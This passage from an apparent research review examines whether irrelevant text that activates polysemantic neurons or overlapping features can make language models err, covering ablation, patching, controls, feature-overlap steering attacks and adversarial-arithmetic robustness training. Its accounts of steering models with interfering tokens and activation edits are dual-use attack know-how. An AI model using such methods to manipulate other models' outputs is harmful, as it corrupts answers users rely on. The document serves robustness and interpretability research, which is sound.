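The researchers also used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. They set the output of a whole attention component or MLP to zero, again one layer at a time. In Qwen, switching off some layer's MLP corrected 29 of the 60 flips, and switching off some layer's attention corrected 24. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a success at any one of Qwen's 28 layers counted, since some wrong answers will turn right by chance when a model is disturbed in that many ways. Han and colleagues also warn that setting a component to zero may not reflect how the model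 normally works.

Tracing a flip to one layer does not identify a single neuron, since each layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of them. A flip caused by a new name or a price written differently also may not involve two unrelated concepts. Even after the layer was found, Han and colleagues' best repair corrected only 12.2% of Llama's flips.

### A pun on "bank"

Questions with ambiguous words are the easiest to mistake for neuron-targeted tests. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of language that is ambiguous in its words, grammar or sound. They added variants with reordered words, synonyms and random changes. When they asked models to identify the ambiguity, the models did so unreliably. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, detected it with accuracy that sometimes exceeded 90%.

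The models therefore contained the information even when their answers didn't reflect it. A wrong answer about a pun doesn't imply that the model has mixed up the two meanings internally, let alone that the same neuron responds to both.

The following question is an ambiguity test: "Mia has £30 in the bank. She leaves a £10 note on the bank of a river. How much does she have in the bank?" The correct answer is £30, but a model that confuses the two meanings of "bank" might answer £40. The question becomes a neuron-targeted test only if the tester names a neuron that fires on both money and rivers, and can still produce the error after removing the pun by changing the second sentence to "She leaves a £10 note beside a river." As a control, the tester could replace the river with a bus stop. If the model still gives £40, it is adding up every sum of money in the question, and the error doesn't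 depend on the pun or the neuron.

### Tests that activate many neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. In theory, a test set that exercises more of the network should find more of its faults. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, checked this for language models using seven measures of coverage. Some count the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. Others divide each neuron's usual activation range into as many as 100 intervals and count how many the tests reach, or look for activations outside that range.

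They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then altered them in two ways. Some changes, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged. Others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the answer wrong. If coverage were a good guide to errors, adding the misleading inputs should raise it much more than adding the harmless ones.

Inputs that fooled the model raised coverage only slightly more than harmless changes did. The difference was about 0.3 percentage points, averaged over 33 combinations of measure and type of model. With Llama-2 and a high threshold, misspellings that fooled the model raised coverage from 37.1% to 41.7%, but harmless changes generally raised it almost as much, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide the search for misleading inputs produced slightly more of them. The paper gives the increase as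 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the input, which would hide the high activation at a single token that a neuron-targeted test looks for. If a neuron has an activation of 6 at the token where the model answers and 0 at the other 39, its average is only 0.15.

A coverage tool can also count the John neuron as covered after one passage about the Gospels, without testing whether text about password cracking disturbs the model's answers about the Gospels.

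### Distracting sentences

Questions with an added irrelevant sentence look most like neuron-targeted ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this method well known by inserting clauses that don't affect the calculation, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that when an irrelevant sentence was added, most models did about as well as before if it contained no numbers, and much worse if it did. A control therefore has to contain the same numbers as the interfering text. The result is also discouraging for neuron-targeted tests, which mostly leave out extra numbers and so rely on the kind of sentence that models handle well.

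Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, provide a good model for such controls. For every distracting clause, they wrote a filler clause with the same numbers, unrelated to any calculation, and made the two prompts equally long. They then took problems that Llama-3.3-70B solved with the filler but failed with the distraction, and patched the model's running state from the filler run into the distraction run. Patching at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it restored only 10%. The damage therefore happens between those layers, where the model also selects which operations to perform.

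Within that range, Qu and Gomes picked out 297 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose reading of the distracting clause pushed the model either toward or away from using it. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that pushed away corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of 135 random heads.

That 19% means that nearly one failure in five went away when the researchers disturbed the model more or less arbitrarily. A tester who corrects a few errors by changing a targeted neuron may therefore have only disturbed the model in a similar way. However, the random heads all came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chosen heads differ from others in the same layers.

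Qu and Gomes also checked whether the model makes the kind of error their explanation predicts. On problems that the model normally solves, switching off all 297 heads reduced accuracy to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off random heads. Two people who didn't know which heads were off then read samples of the failures. They agreed that the model had chosen the wrong operations in 91% of the failures with the 297 heads off and 10% of those with random heads off.

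This is close to the standard a neuron-targeted test must meet, but the proposed cause is a set of attention heads that process a clause incorrectly, rather than a neuron shared by two concepts.

A distracting sentence written without neurons in mind is an ordinary distraction test, even if it happens to activate a polysemantic neuron. A researcher can turn it into a neuron-targeted test afterwards, but has to avoid picking a neuron just because it fits the failure. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. If holding a neuron at its usual value corrected a given error by chance for one in a thousand of them, about 459 would look responsible. The researcher can guard against this by choosing the neuron using some of the failed questions and then testing the claim on new ones.

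In a neuron-targeted test, text alone must cause the unmodified model to fail, and the tester then intervenes to explain the failure. Directly editing activations, as Du and colleagues did to turn 136 into 137, provides only the intervention. Such an edit can show what neurons are able to do, but it may use values or combinations that no text would produce.

### Holding the neuron at its usual value

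A reader's 2024 comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a post by the founders of a research lab that makes tools for inspecting models, gives a small example of the intervention. The reader describes asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The lab's tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

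This fits the idea of a shared neuron very well. But it covers one question and has no control, and the reader chose the neurons after seeing the failure. Suppressing the neurons might also have changed answers that were right before.

A two-by-two design deals with these gaps. The tester runs many questions with the control text and with the interfering text, and runs each version twice, once with the neuron free to vary and once with it held at its usual value. Here is an invented result:

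| | Neuron free | Neuron held |
|---|---|---|
| Control text | 90% | 90% |
| Interfering text | 80% | 88% |

With the neuron free, the interfering text costs 10 percentage points. With the neuron held, it costs 2. The part of the loss that depends on the neuron is the difference between these costs:

$$(90 - 80) - (90 - 88) = 8$$

So eight of the ten lost points depend on the neuron, and the other two have some other source. The calculation compares the drop in accuracy in each column because holding the neuron might help or harm the model whatever text it reads. If accuracy with the control text had also risen from 90% to 98%, the result would be 10 − 10 = 0, because the neuron would be lowering accuracy by the same amount with either text.

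Zero is often the wrong choice for the "usual value." In the invented Gospel example, the John neuron's activation was −1 with the control. Setting it to zero would remove both the interference and the neuron's normal contribution, so the tester should hold it at −1.

The value patched into a control's run can't come from that same run, because the patch would change nothing and the second 90% would be guaranteed. The tester should average the neuron's activation over several other controls, token by token, which is another reason to match their lengths.

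It also matters where in the prompt the tester holds the neuron. Holding it at every token captures its whole effect. If holding it only at the token where the answer begins works equally well, the neuron is acting on the answer there. If not, it is probably acting earlier, on the added sentence. The tester should read the values from the neuron itself rather than from an SAE. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that a small change in wording can shift SAE readings without a matching change in the model's representations or output.

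Percentages alone can mislead when there are few questions. With 100 questions, a rise from 80% to 88% is a net gain of eight correct answers. If eight answers change from wrong to right and none change the other way, the result is unlikely to be luck, because eight coin tosses all come up heads only once in 256 tries. If 14 answers improve and six get worse, the net gain is still eight, but at least 14 of the 20 changes would be improvements by chance about 6% of the time. The tester should therefore report the changes in both directions.

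### Objections and controls

Other neurons can hide the target's role. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.7 in score and the interfering text makes two neurons each add 0.8 to the wrong answer. Holding one fixed still leaves a push of 0.8, so the model still fails, and an experimenter who tests the neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Now suppose each adds 0.6. Together they add 1.2 and the model fails, but holding either one fixed leaves 0.6 and corrects the answer, so each seems to account for the whole failure. It is therefore safer to say that lost points "depend on" a neuron than that the neuron caused them all. Han and colleagues suspect redundancy among neurons in Mistral and Qwen.

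As a control, the tester holds the suspected neurons fixed together as well as separately, and also runs the experiment in reverse. In the reverse experiment, the tester keeps the control text and sets the neuron to the value it has with the interfering text. If accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%, the neuron can produce the errors without the interfering text. Later neurons may also change in response to an intervention and partly cancel it. The tester can check for this by keeping them at their values from before the intervention while changing only the target neuron.

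Apart from compensation, an error can be hard to locate because attention and neurons may both contribute to it. The reader who fixed the "berry" question found that the fix looked much like the one for a better-known mistake, in which Llama answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tried to repair the 9.11 mistake in the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It treats the error as a matter of format, comparing prompts that differ in details as small as a "Q:" before the question. The neuron and attention accounts could both be right, since attention might carry something about the format to neurons that then push toward the wrong answer. A two-by-two result for the neurons alone wouldn't reveal the earlier step.

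Holding a neuron fixed may also disturb its other functions. In the invented table, accuracy with the control text stays at 90%, but it would also do so if the intervention broke five answers and corrected five others. The tester should compare the answers question by question and add some questions on unrelated subjects.

The best check on general disturbance is to change the activations of random neurons in the same layer by similar amounts and measure how many errors disappear. If that alone raises accuracy from 80% to 83%, only about five of the eight recovered points are specific to the target. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a roughly 20-hour exploratory project on polysemantic neurons in Gemma-2-2B, used two more checks: pushing a neuron the other way, which should have the opposite effect, and making the same change at an irrelevant token, which should do little. It reports large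 effects that passed all three checks, but with less confidence that they extend to other tasks and models.

The most obvious objection is that the interfering text may just make an item harder. *GSM-Symbolic* and later work leave little doubt that small changes can alter a model's answers. But *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) observes that in most such studies the effect can't be separated from other demands of the task, such as subject knowledge, multi-step reasoning or ignoring a distraction. For example, a model might do worse on a Gospel question that opens with a password program only because the question is odd.

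A second control on the same topic can separate the two explanations. For the John neuron, the tester would look for a sentence about passwords that leaves the neuron at its usual value, such as one about choosing a longer password. If accuracy falls to 80% with that sentence too, the topic is making the questions harder and the neuron isn't needed to explain the drop. If accuracy stays near 90%, the topic alone doesn't explain the drop.

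The tester can also make the questions harder without involving the neuron, for example by making the wording clumsier until accuracy drops to 80%. Holding the neuron at its usual value should then make almost no difference. If it raises accuracy to 88% here too, the holding procedure is helping the model with hard questions in general, and the eight-point gain in the original experiment is not evidence of interference.

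## What experiments on language models have found

The third premise is that text alone can trigger errors caused by shared neurons. The closest direct evidence comes from *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, which Gong, Lai and Song first posted in May 2025, and from a much revised version, *Signal in the Noise*, which they published with James Evans at ICLR 2026. They found that words with no obvious link to a topic can make a model slightly more likely to mention it, but they did not test whether such words make a model answer a question wrongly.

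### Finding pairs that overlap

Gong and colleagues worked mainly with two small, old models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, because the public site Neuronpedia has SAEs for every layer of both. Each SAE feature has a direction in activation space and a short description, written by GPT-4o-mini, of the text that activates it. The cosine similarity of two features' directions measures how much the features interfere. To measure how related the features are, the researchers used a language model to turn each description into a vector that reflects its meaning, then computed the cosine similarity of the vectors. They looked for pairs of features with similar directions but dissimilar descriptions.

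SAEs often split a concept into several features, such as one for each breed of dog, and the features for two breeds shouldn't count as unrelated. Gong and colleagues therefore grouped similar features using agglomerative clustering, which starts with each feature in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until no two are more similar than a cutoff, here 0.5. They took interfering features only from outside the target's group and sorted them into bands by overlap, from 0–0.1 up to 0.4 and above. In the later version, they repeated the comparison with stricter limits on similarity of meaning, from 0.40 down to 0.15. The pattern also held when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the descriptions, though that check covered only one layer.

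Few features had an overlap above 0.4 with any other feature, and most of those pairs were similar in meaning. But an SAE with 32,768 features has more than 500 million possible pairs, so even a tiny share can still be many to test.

### Four ways to intervene

Gong and colleagues tried to push models toward a target feature, such as one for place names, in four ways:

1. **Feature direction.** They added the direction of an interfering feature to the model's activations. This requires an SAE and the ability to edit activations.
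2. **Token gradient.** They took a word that strongly activates the interfering feature, used gradients to calculate a direction from it, and added that direction instead. This requires access to the model's internals but not an SAE for that model.
3. **Prepended text.** They put words that activate the interfering feature in front of the prompt. Anyone who can write a prompt can do this.
4. **Single neuron.** They multiplied one neuron's activation by a chosen number, which again requires internal access.

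The paper describes the second method as black-box when it is applied to larger models. But the method still involves calculating gradients and editing activations, so only prepended text resembles a real test item.

The prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "In the next week, we will go to". DeepSeek-V3 wrote three for each token in a model's vocabulary, about 150,000 per model. The main score looks at the model's ten likeliest next tokens:

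$$c = \sum_{t} p_t\, \max_{\bar t}\, \cos(e_t, e_{\bar t})$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, and $\bar t$ runs over the target set, a set of tokens close to the target. If "Berlin" is in the target set and has a probability of 20%, and "our" has a probability of 10% and a similarity of 0.1 to the set, they add 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21 to the score. The effect of an intervention is the change in this score.

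The score can reward a shift toward the opposite of the target concept. In one published example, the target was "expressions of sadness" and the prompt was "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly", but the words that entered the top ten were "grateful", "blessed" and "excited". This can happen because people use emotion words in similar sentences, so models tend to represent them similarly.

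Adding an interfering feature's direction moved the output toward the target, and larger overlaps had larger effects, as the arithmetic of interference predicts. The experiment mainly adds evidence that later layers don't fully cancel this effect.

These results are also closer to a best case than a typical one, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and kept the most effective. In the first version, they excluded cases where the output moved further toward the interfering feature's own topic than toward the target. Effects in GPT-2-Small were roughly a hundred times weaker than in Pythia-70M, and still about ten times weaker after the researchers removed targets whose own directions barely affected the output.

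### What prepended text can do

Gong and colleagues prepended short passages that strongly activate an interfering feature to the input of the two small models. They trimmed or padded the passages to see whether the effect increased, and recorded the best case. The shift toward the target was about a tenth as large as the shift from editing activations directly, though it still grew with the overlap.

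In GPT-2-Small, another measure, the combined probability of target tokens in the top ten, rose between tenfold and a hundredfold. But even a hundredfold rise would almost never change the answer if the probability started at 0.01%, because it would only reach 1%.

To compare more models, including larger ones, Gong and colleagues prepended loose tokens instead of passages. For example, adding "(placement from placement)" before "In the next weekend we will go to" raised the probability of "Paris" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.1 percentage points. In the later version, a trial succeeds if a token of the target type rises into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. High-interference tokens activate features that overlap the target by at least 0.5 in Pythia-70M or 0.3 in GPT-2-Small. Low-interference tokens come from features with overlaps between 0.2 and those thresholds, and random tokens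 are the rest. For the three larger models, they reused the tokens found with the two small ones.

The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, predicted locations in 28.21% of trials with high-interference tokens, 23.09% with low-interference tokens and 24.48% with random ones. Actual location words raised the rate to only 37.23%, so high-interference tokens produced a bit under a third of the increase over random tokens that location words did. But for numbers in GPT-2-Small, high-interference tokens had a lower rate than random ones (30.33% compared with 34.71%).

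The study covers eight types of target (locations, numbers, science, people, animals, emotions, colours and times) in five models. High-interference tokens beat random ones in 29 of the 40 combinations of target type and model, and the researchers mark 23 of those differences as statistically significant. High-interference tokens also beat low-interference ones in 27 combinations. Their average advantage over random tokens is about 1.2 percentage points. The table gives that advantage for each model, alongside the figures for locations in both versions of the study.

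| Model | Locations, first version (top 10) | Locations, later version (top 30) | All eight types, later version (top 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2-Small | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 11.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | not tested | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The advantage for locations fell by at least 60% in all four models that appear in both versions. The change from the top 10 to the top 30 can't be the whole reason, because any trial that succeeded under the old rule would also succeed under the new one. But the success rate of high-interference tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 27.64% to 20.78%, so the sentences or tokens must have changed too. The later figures are the better guide because they cover more topics and one more model.

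### Does the effect transfer between models?

Gong and colleagues take the results in larger models as evidence that different models share a hidden structure. Their strongest results come from the token-gradient method, though it required editing activations. After they tuned its strength, the method brought relevant tokens into the top ten more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions. We would expect these results if models trained on similar text arrange their features similarly, as some toy networks do.

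The evidence from prepended tokens is more ambiguous. If overlap inside a model caused the effect, it should be clearest in the two models where the researchers measured overlap. But in one of them, Pythia-70M, high-interference tokens did slightly worse on average than random ones. The results were most consistent in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where the researchers had not measured overlap. In that model, high-interference tokens did better than low-interference ones for all eight types and better than random ones for seven.

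Larger models may have a cleaner version of the same structure. The token sets could also differ in ways unrelated to overlap. In the first version, many high-interference tokens were punctuation-like, such as line breaks, which could change what sort of text a model predicts next. The later version removed every token that the high- and low-interference sets had in common. For locations in Pythia-70M, this cut the high-interference set from 10,185 tokens to 650. A better control would match each remaining token with a random one of the same frequency and kind.

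The results for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct also suggest that the topic of the prepended words doesn't fully explain their effect. The model predicted an animal in 26.09% of trials when animal words were prepended, compared with 38.47% when random tokens were prepended. For locations, the two rates were almost equal.

### Single neurons and super-neurons

Only the fourth intervention acts on individual neurons, and it doesn't use text. The researchers counted how many groups of features each neuron was strongly connected to, this time with a clustering cutoff of 0.4. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons had only one or two groups, while a few "super-neurons" had more than 500. They then masked neurons by reducing their activations, or amplified the activations by a factor of up to 20.

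Neurons connected to more groups generally shifted the output more. But masking super-neurons had less effect than masking neurons with fewer connections, although amplifying them shifted the output far more than amplifying any other group of neurons.

The masking results are discouraging for testers because they suggest that a super-neuron's ordinary contribution matters little, or that other neurons make up for its loss. Its large effect appears at activations that a prompt may never produce. Multiplication also produces larger changes in neurons that are already more active. Multiplying an activation of 2 by 20 adds 38, but multiplying 0.1 by 20 adds only 1.9. To test whether the number of meanings itself matters, researchers would have to compare neurons with similar usual activations and keep the changes within the range that real text produces.

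### Are the pairs really unrelated?

If two separately trained models both place a pair of features close together, the overlap is probably not an accident, and something in the training text may connect the features. Gong and colleagues looked for such connections in 459,229 feature pairs that GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M had in common. Each pair had an overlap above 0.4 and a similarity of meaning below 0.2. They prompted DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini to judge whether each pair had a plausible hidden relation, and at least one of the two answered yes for 27.7% of the pairs.

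Some of the links make sense. A feature for the effects of prison overlapped with one for statistics, and texts about prisons often contain statistics. Others, such as the link between New Guinea and file compression, remained obscure. Neither model identified a link between Beethoven and words of annoyance, but the researchers suggested his deafness and suffering as a possible connection.

The two annotators didn't agree very well. GPT-5-mini found a relation in 26.8% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 9.5%. They gave the same label 80.9% of the time, but would have done so about 69% of the time by chance, because both mostly answered no. These figures imply that both models found a relation in about 8.6% of pairs. There is no comparison figure for how often they would find relations between features that don't overlap.

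In a second test, the researchers matched each of 3,800 high-overlap pairs with a pair from the same layer that had almost the same similarity of meaning but an overlap below 0.1. GPT-5-mini judged the high-overlap pair to be more related 64.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The difference is modest, but with this many pairs it is very unlikely to be luck. Some features whose descriptions look unrelated therefore do seem to have something in common.

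According to a slide summarising *Signal in the Noise*, superposition is "NOT random". That makes the wrong answers easier to predict, but an error may come from a sensible association, like the one between beaches and sand. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that networks are especially likely to store such associations as overlaps when space is limited and training penalises large weights. If a sentence about prisons made a model answer an arithmetic question with a percentage, the control sentence would need to be just as strongly linked to percentages without activating the target neuron.

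A shared word may also link two features. One pair in the annotation study consists of a feature for playing cards and a feature for studies by economists, one of whom is named Card. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured the effect of shared words using 407 words that have several meanings. It compared neuron activations for the same word in two different senses with activations for two different words that share a sense. In all nine models, the same word in different senses produced more overlap. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. This difference was 45% of the gap between pairs that shared both word and meaning and pairs that shared neither.

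SAEs don't remove this problem. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words didn't distinguish the words' senses. One feature in a GPT-2 SAE responded to 232 ambiguous words and fired on 47.5% of all inputs, but its automatic label described it as detecting "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Gong and colleagues judge meaning from labels like these, so two features may look unrelated only because one label is wrong. A tester should read the passages that activate a feature as well as its label, and check that the interfering text shares no words or word fragments with the question.

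Neurons that ignore the sense of a word also seem to matter less to the output than those that distinguish senses. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of sense-distinguishing neurons with their averages. In models with up to 345 million parameters, this changed the output three to five times as much as doing the same to an equal number of other neurons. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. A neuron that responds to many things is therefore not necessarily a good target.

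### From shifted predictions to wrong answers

The prompt "In the next week, we will go to" has no single right answer, so a model that becomes more likely to continue it with "Berlin" than "our" hasn't made a mistake. The prompt experiments therefore support only part of the third premise, that irrelevant text can shift a prediction.

The shifts also look too small to change many answers. Even if the 1.1 points that "Paris" gained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came entirely from the leading answer, "Paris" would overtake that answer only if it had been less than 2.2 points behind.

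Gong and colleagues ran one test with right and wrong answers, using 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They added 174 of their location vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time, at a quarter of the original strength. Accuracy was 77.2% before any vector was added. It fell with 149 of the vectors and rose with 25, and the average reduction was 2.77%. If that means percentage points, it is about 14 of the 500 questions.

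Unlike a neuron-targeted test, this one was meant to show whether an intervention could go unnoticed. The researchers therefore highlighted vectors that lowered accuracy by less than 1% but still pushed the model toward locations. They also edited activations instead of adding interfering text. Random vectors of the same size might have lowered accuracy just as much.

The researchers list three main limitations. SAE features are unstable and depend on how the SAE is trained. Each steering intervention uses one interfering feature in one layer, although combinations might be stronger. They also measure only the effect on the next token and leave harder tasks in larger models for future work. They released their code but withheld the full list of directions that the two small models share, because it could help people misuse the vulnerability. Anyone repeating the study would have to rebuild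 that list.

Searches up to December 2026 turned up no independent replication of the prompt results and no test of the same kind of text on questions with checkable answers. The two-by-two design, in which a tester holds the suspected neurons fixed, would suit such a test, and the most effective passages could serve as the interfering text.

Among later studies, the one by Lu and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because it counts wrong answers to readable questions. They found a correlation of −0.855 between overlap and accuracy across groups of two-step questions. For single questions, the correlation is −0.210, so overlap accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model answers correctly. For facts in other languages, the correlations range from −0.081 in Chinese to −0.288 in Dutch.

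The result for two-step questions also depends on a correction. Prompts of the same type produce similar activations in the model, which can hide the overlap between the concepts themselves. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation for each type before measuring overlap. Without this step the correlation is +0.178, which would mean that more overlap goes with *better* answers. The correction is reasonable, since the expected trend also appears within individual prompt types. But the researchers identified the types by looking at plots, and another team might divide them differently.

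Even a weak correlation can help a tester choose questions. In Dutch, the model got 22% of the facts wrong, so a random order of questions would score about 0.22 on a measure of how well it puts failures first. Lu and colleagues' ranking by overlap scored 0.42. In Korean the improvement over a random order was much smaller, from 0.71 to 0.77. However, answering these questions requires both overlapping concepts, whereas a neuron-targeted test adds an irrelevant one.

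Another way to test the role of overlap is to reduce it and see whether interventions become cleaner. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) does this with a penalty that pushes features toward right angles, and scores how much of a reference text reappears in the output. The strongest penalty raised this score from 0.761 to 0.819 on animal texts but hardly changed it on location texts, where it went from 0.898 to 0.894. These interventions were made inside the model, so the results don't show whether less overlap would also protect it from an irrelevant sentence.

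## What robustness gains have been shown

Nobody seems to have trained or repaired a language model on neuron-targeted questions and measured the gain in robustness. *Signal in the Noise* mentions defences only as a possible use of its findings. The case for the fourth premise, that repair improves robustness, must therefore rest on related work, most of which measures something else.

### Networks with less mixed neurons

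If shared neurons cause errors, networks with fewer of them should be more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this mainly on image models in *Beyond Interpretability*. They trained a standard network on unlabelled pictures and compared its features with two less polysemantic sets. One came from an SAE fitted to the finished network, and the other from non-negative contrastive learning, which keeps activations from going negative during training and leaves most units inactive on most pictures. They then made some of the training labels wrong and trained a simple classifier on each set of features. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

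| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over 99 other classes, so the right label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. The classifier may instead memorise the individual errors, but less mixed features seem to make that harder. Less mixed features also did better when the researchers added random noise to the test pictures, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. When the researchers retrained the whole network on a tenth of the labelled pictures, keeping activations non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points.

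These tests differ from a question that targets neurons. Wrong labels are a fault in the training data rather than in the question. Random noise also isn't much like an attack. In Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers, random directions had almost nothing in common with the best attack.

Zhang and colleagues also give a proof for a very small case, but it is weaker than it looks. An input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its class depends on which is larger. A single-meaning unit reads $x_1$, and a mixed unit reads $x_1 - x_2$. They measure how well a unit separates the classes by

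$$J = \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the unit's average values in the two classes, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations. With correct labels, the mixed unit scores higher because it uses both features. Once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the single-meaning unit scores at least as high.

However, $J$ depends on the scale of the unit. Halving all the mixed unit's values halves the numerator and quarters the denominator, so $J$ doubles, although the classes are no easier to tell apart. With a quarter of the labels wrong, both units score about 2.1, but halving the mixed unit's values raises its score to about 4.2. The proof therefore doesn't explain the experimental gains, though the gains don't depend on it.

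The evidence from language models is thinner. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, and with their own version, which forbids negative values in the add-on. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, accuracy was 92.8% with LoRA and 94.8% with their version. On Dolly, a set of instructions, the score for overlap with reference answers was 14.1 with LoRA and 14.5 with their version.

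They also checked whether fine-tuning made the model's replies more harmful. An automatic judge gave the replies an average harm score of 4.8 before fine-tuning, where lower is better. After training on SST-2, the score was 7.9 with LoRA and 3.5 with the new version, but after training on Dolly the scores were almost equal, at 6.1 and 6.0. The researchers counted how many values inside the add-on were zero but didn't measure how many concepts the model's neurons responded to, so the model may have been as polysemantic as before.

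### The case for more mixing

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) trained networks to have fewer single-meaning neurons. They had noticed that switching off a neuron for French reduced performance on French less in larger models than in smaller ones. They suspected that large models do well partly because they rely less on such neurons.

Wang and colleagues' method finds the neuron whose activation is furthest from its average, relative to its usual variation, and replaces that activation with the average. Doing this with ordinary training backfires, because later layers lose the neuron's output and training adjusts the earlier layers to make it fire harder. They therefore reversed the sign of the neuron's training signal, so that the same pressure weakens the neuron.

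The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points in three sizes of image model. More mixing may not be the reason for these gains, because one of the obvious methods also raised the GLUE average, to 79.8, although it made neurons *more* specialised in an image model by the researchers' measure. Some of the benefit could come from occasionally silencing neurons, as in dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training.

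The measure also selects neurons that fire rarely and strongly, whatever they fire on, so it would count such a neuron as single-meaning even if the neuron fired on both password cracking and the Gospels.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the link between a model's size and how specialised its neurons are. They found no consistent relation in either the Pythia models or GPT-2 and its relatives. They recommend encouraging single-meaning neurons, which they did by penalising correlated activations while training models on human preferences. They report that the models then matched those preferences better.

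But uncorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features are rotated by 45 degrees, so each neuron responds to both. The neurons are still uncorrelated if the features are independent and have equal variance.

The results for and against mixing conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tests, where Zhang and colleagues found that less mixed features performed about the same or slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues found an advantage for less mixed features mostly when data were noisy or scarce. None of the three studies tested whether less mixing protects a language model from an irrelevant sentence.

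### Learning from misleading arithmetic

Training on adversarial problems is closer to the proposal, though the problems weren't aimed at neurons. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023), Freeman, Culp and colleagues inserted misleading arguments into one-digit addition problems. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a version of Google's PaLM 2 to give the right sum anyway.

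The training made the model more robust to new arguments from the same source and to most of the attacks the researchers wrote by hand in other styles. When a prompt repeated a false answer, the original model adopted it after only a few copies, but the trained model did so only after thousands. However, arguments in a philosophical style remained as effective as before, and changing a few characters at the end of the prompt sometimes undid the protection.

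Freeman and colleagues trained on between 500 and 30,000 examples, and accuracy on new misleading arguments was about the same throughout. A plausible explanation is that a few hundred examples were enough to teach the model a simple habit, such as ignoring any text between the question and the answer. Neuron-targeted training could teach the same habit, and the model would then do better on new items for reasons unrelated to shared neurons.

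The training also made the model much worse at copying short strings and equations after about 1,000 steps, although its accuracy on the training task was still rising. The model did considerably worse on two tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied set of tests. Its performance on arithmetic word problems didn't change, so testing only arithmetic would have missed the damage. The researchers used a version from step 800 to test other attacks.

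An alternative to the training leaves the model's weights unchanged. A second, larger model revised the first model's answers using written principles, including one about ignoring confusing details. This worked almost as well as the training, but it requires extra computation for every answer.

### Problems that adapt to the model

More recent methods have one model write difficult problems while another learns to solve them. *AR²* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 300 programming problems. A "teacher" model rewrote each one as a more complicated story, and received a higher reward if the "student" model failed to solve it. The rewritten problem was supposed to have the same solution, so the researchers could check the student's program with the original tests.

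The table gives the share of problems that the student solved at the first attempt on three standard coding benchmarks.

| Training | AtCoder | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 85.3% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 19.1% | 87.8% | 19.0% |
| Rewritten problems | 20.3% | 88.6% | 19.7% |

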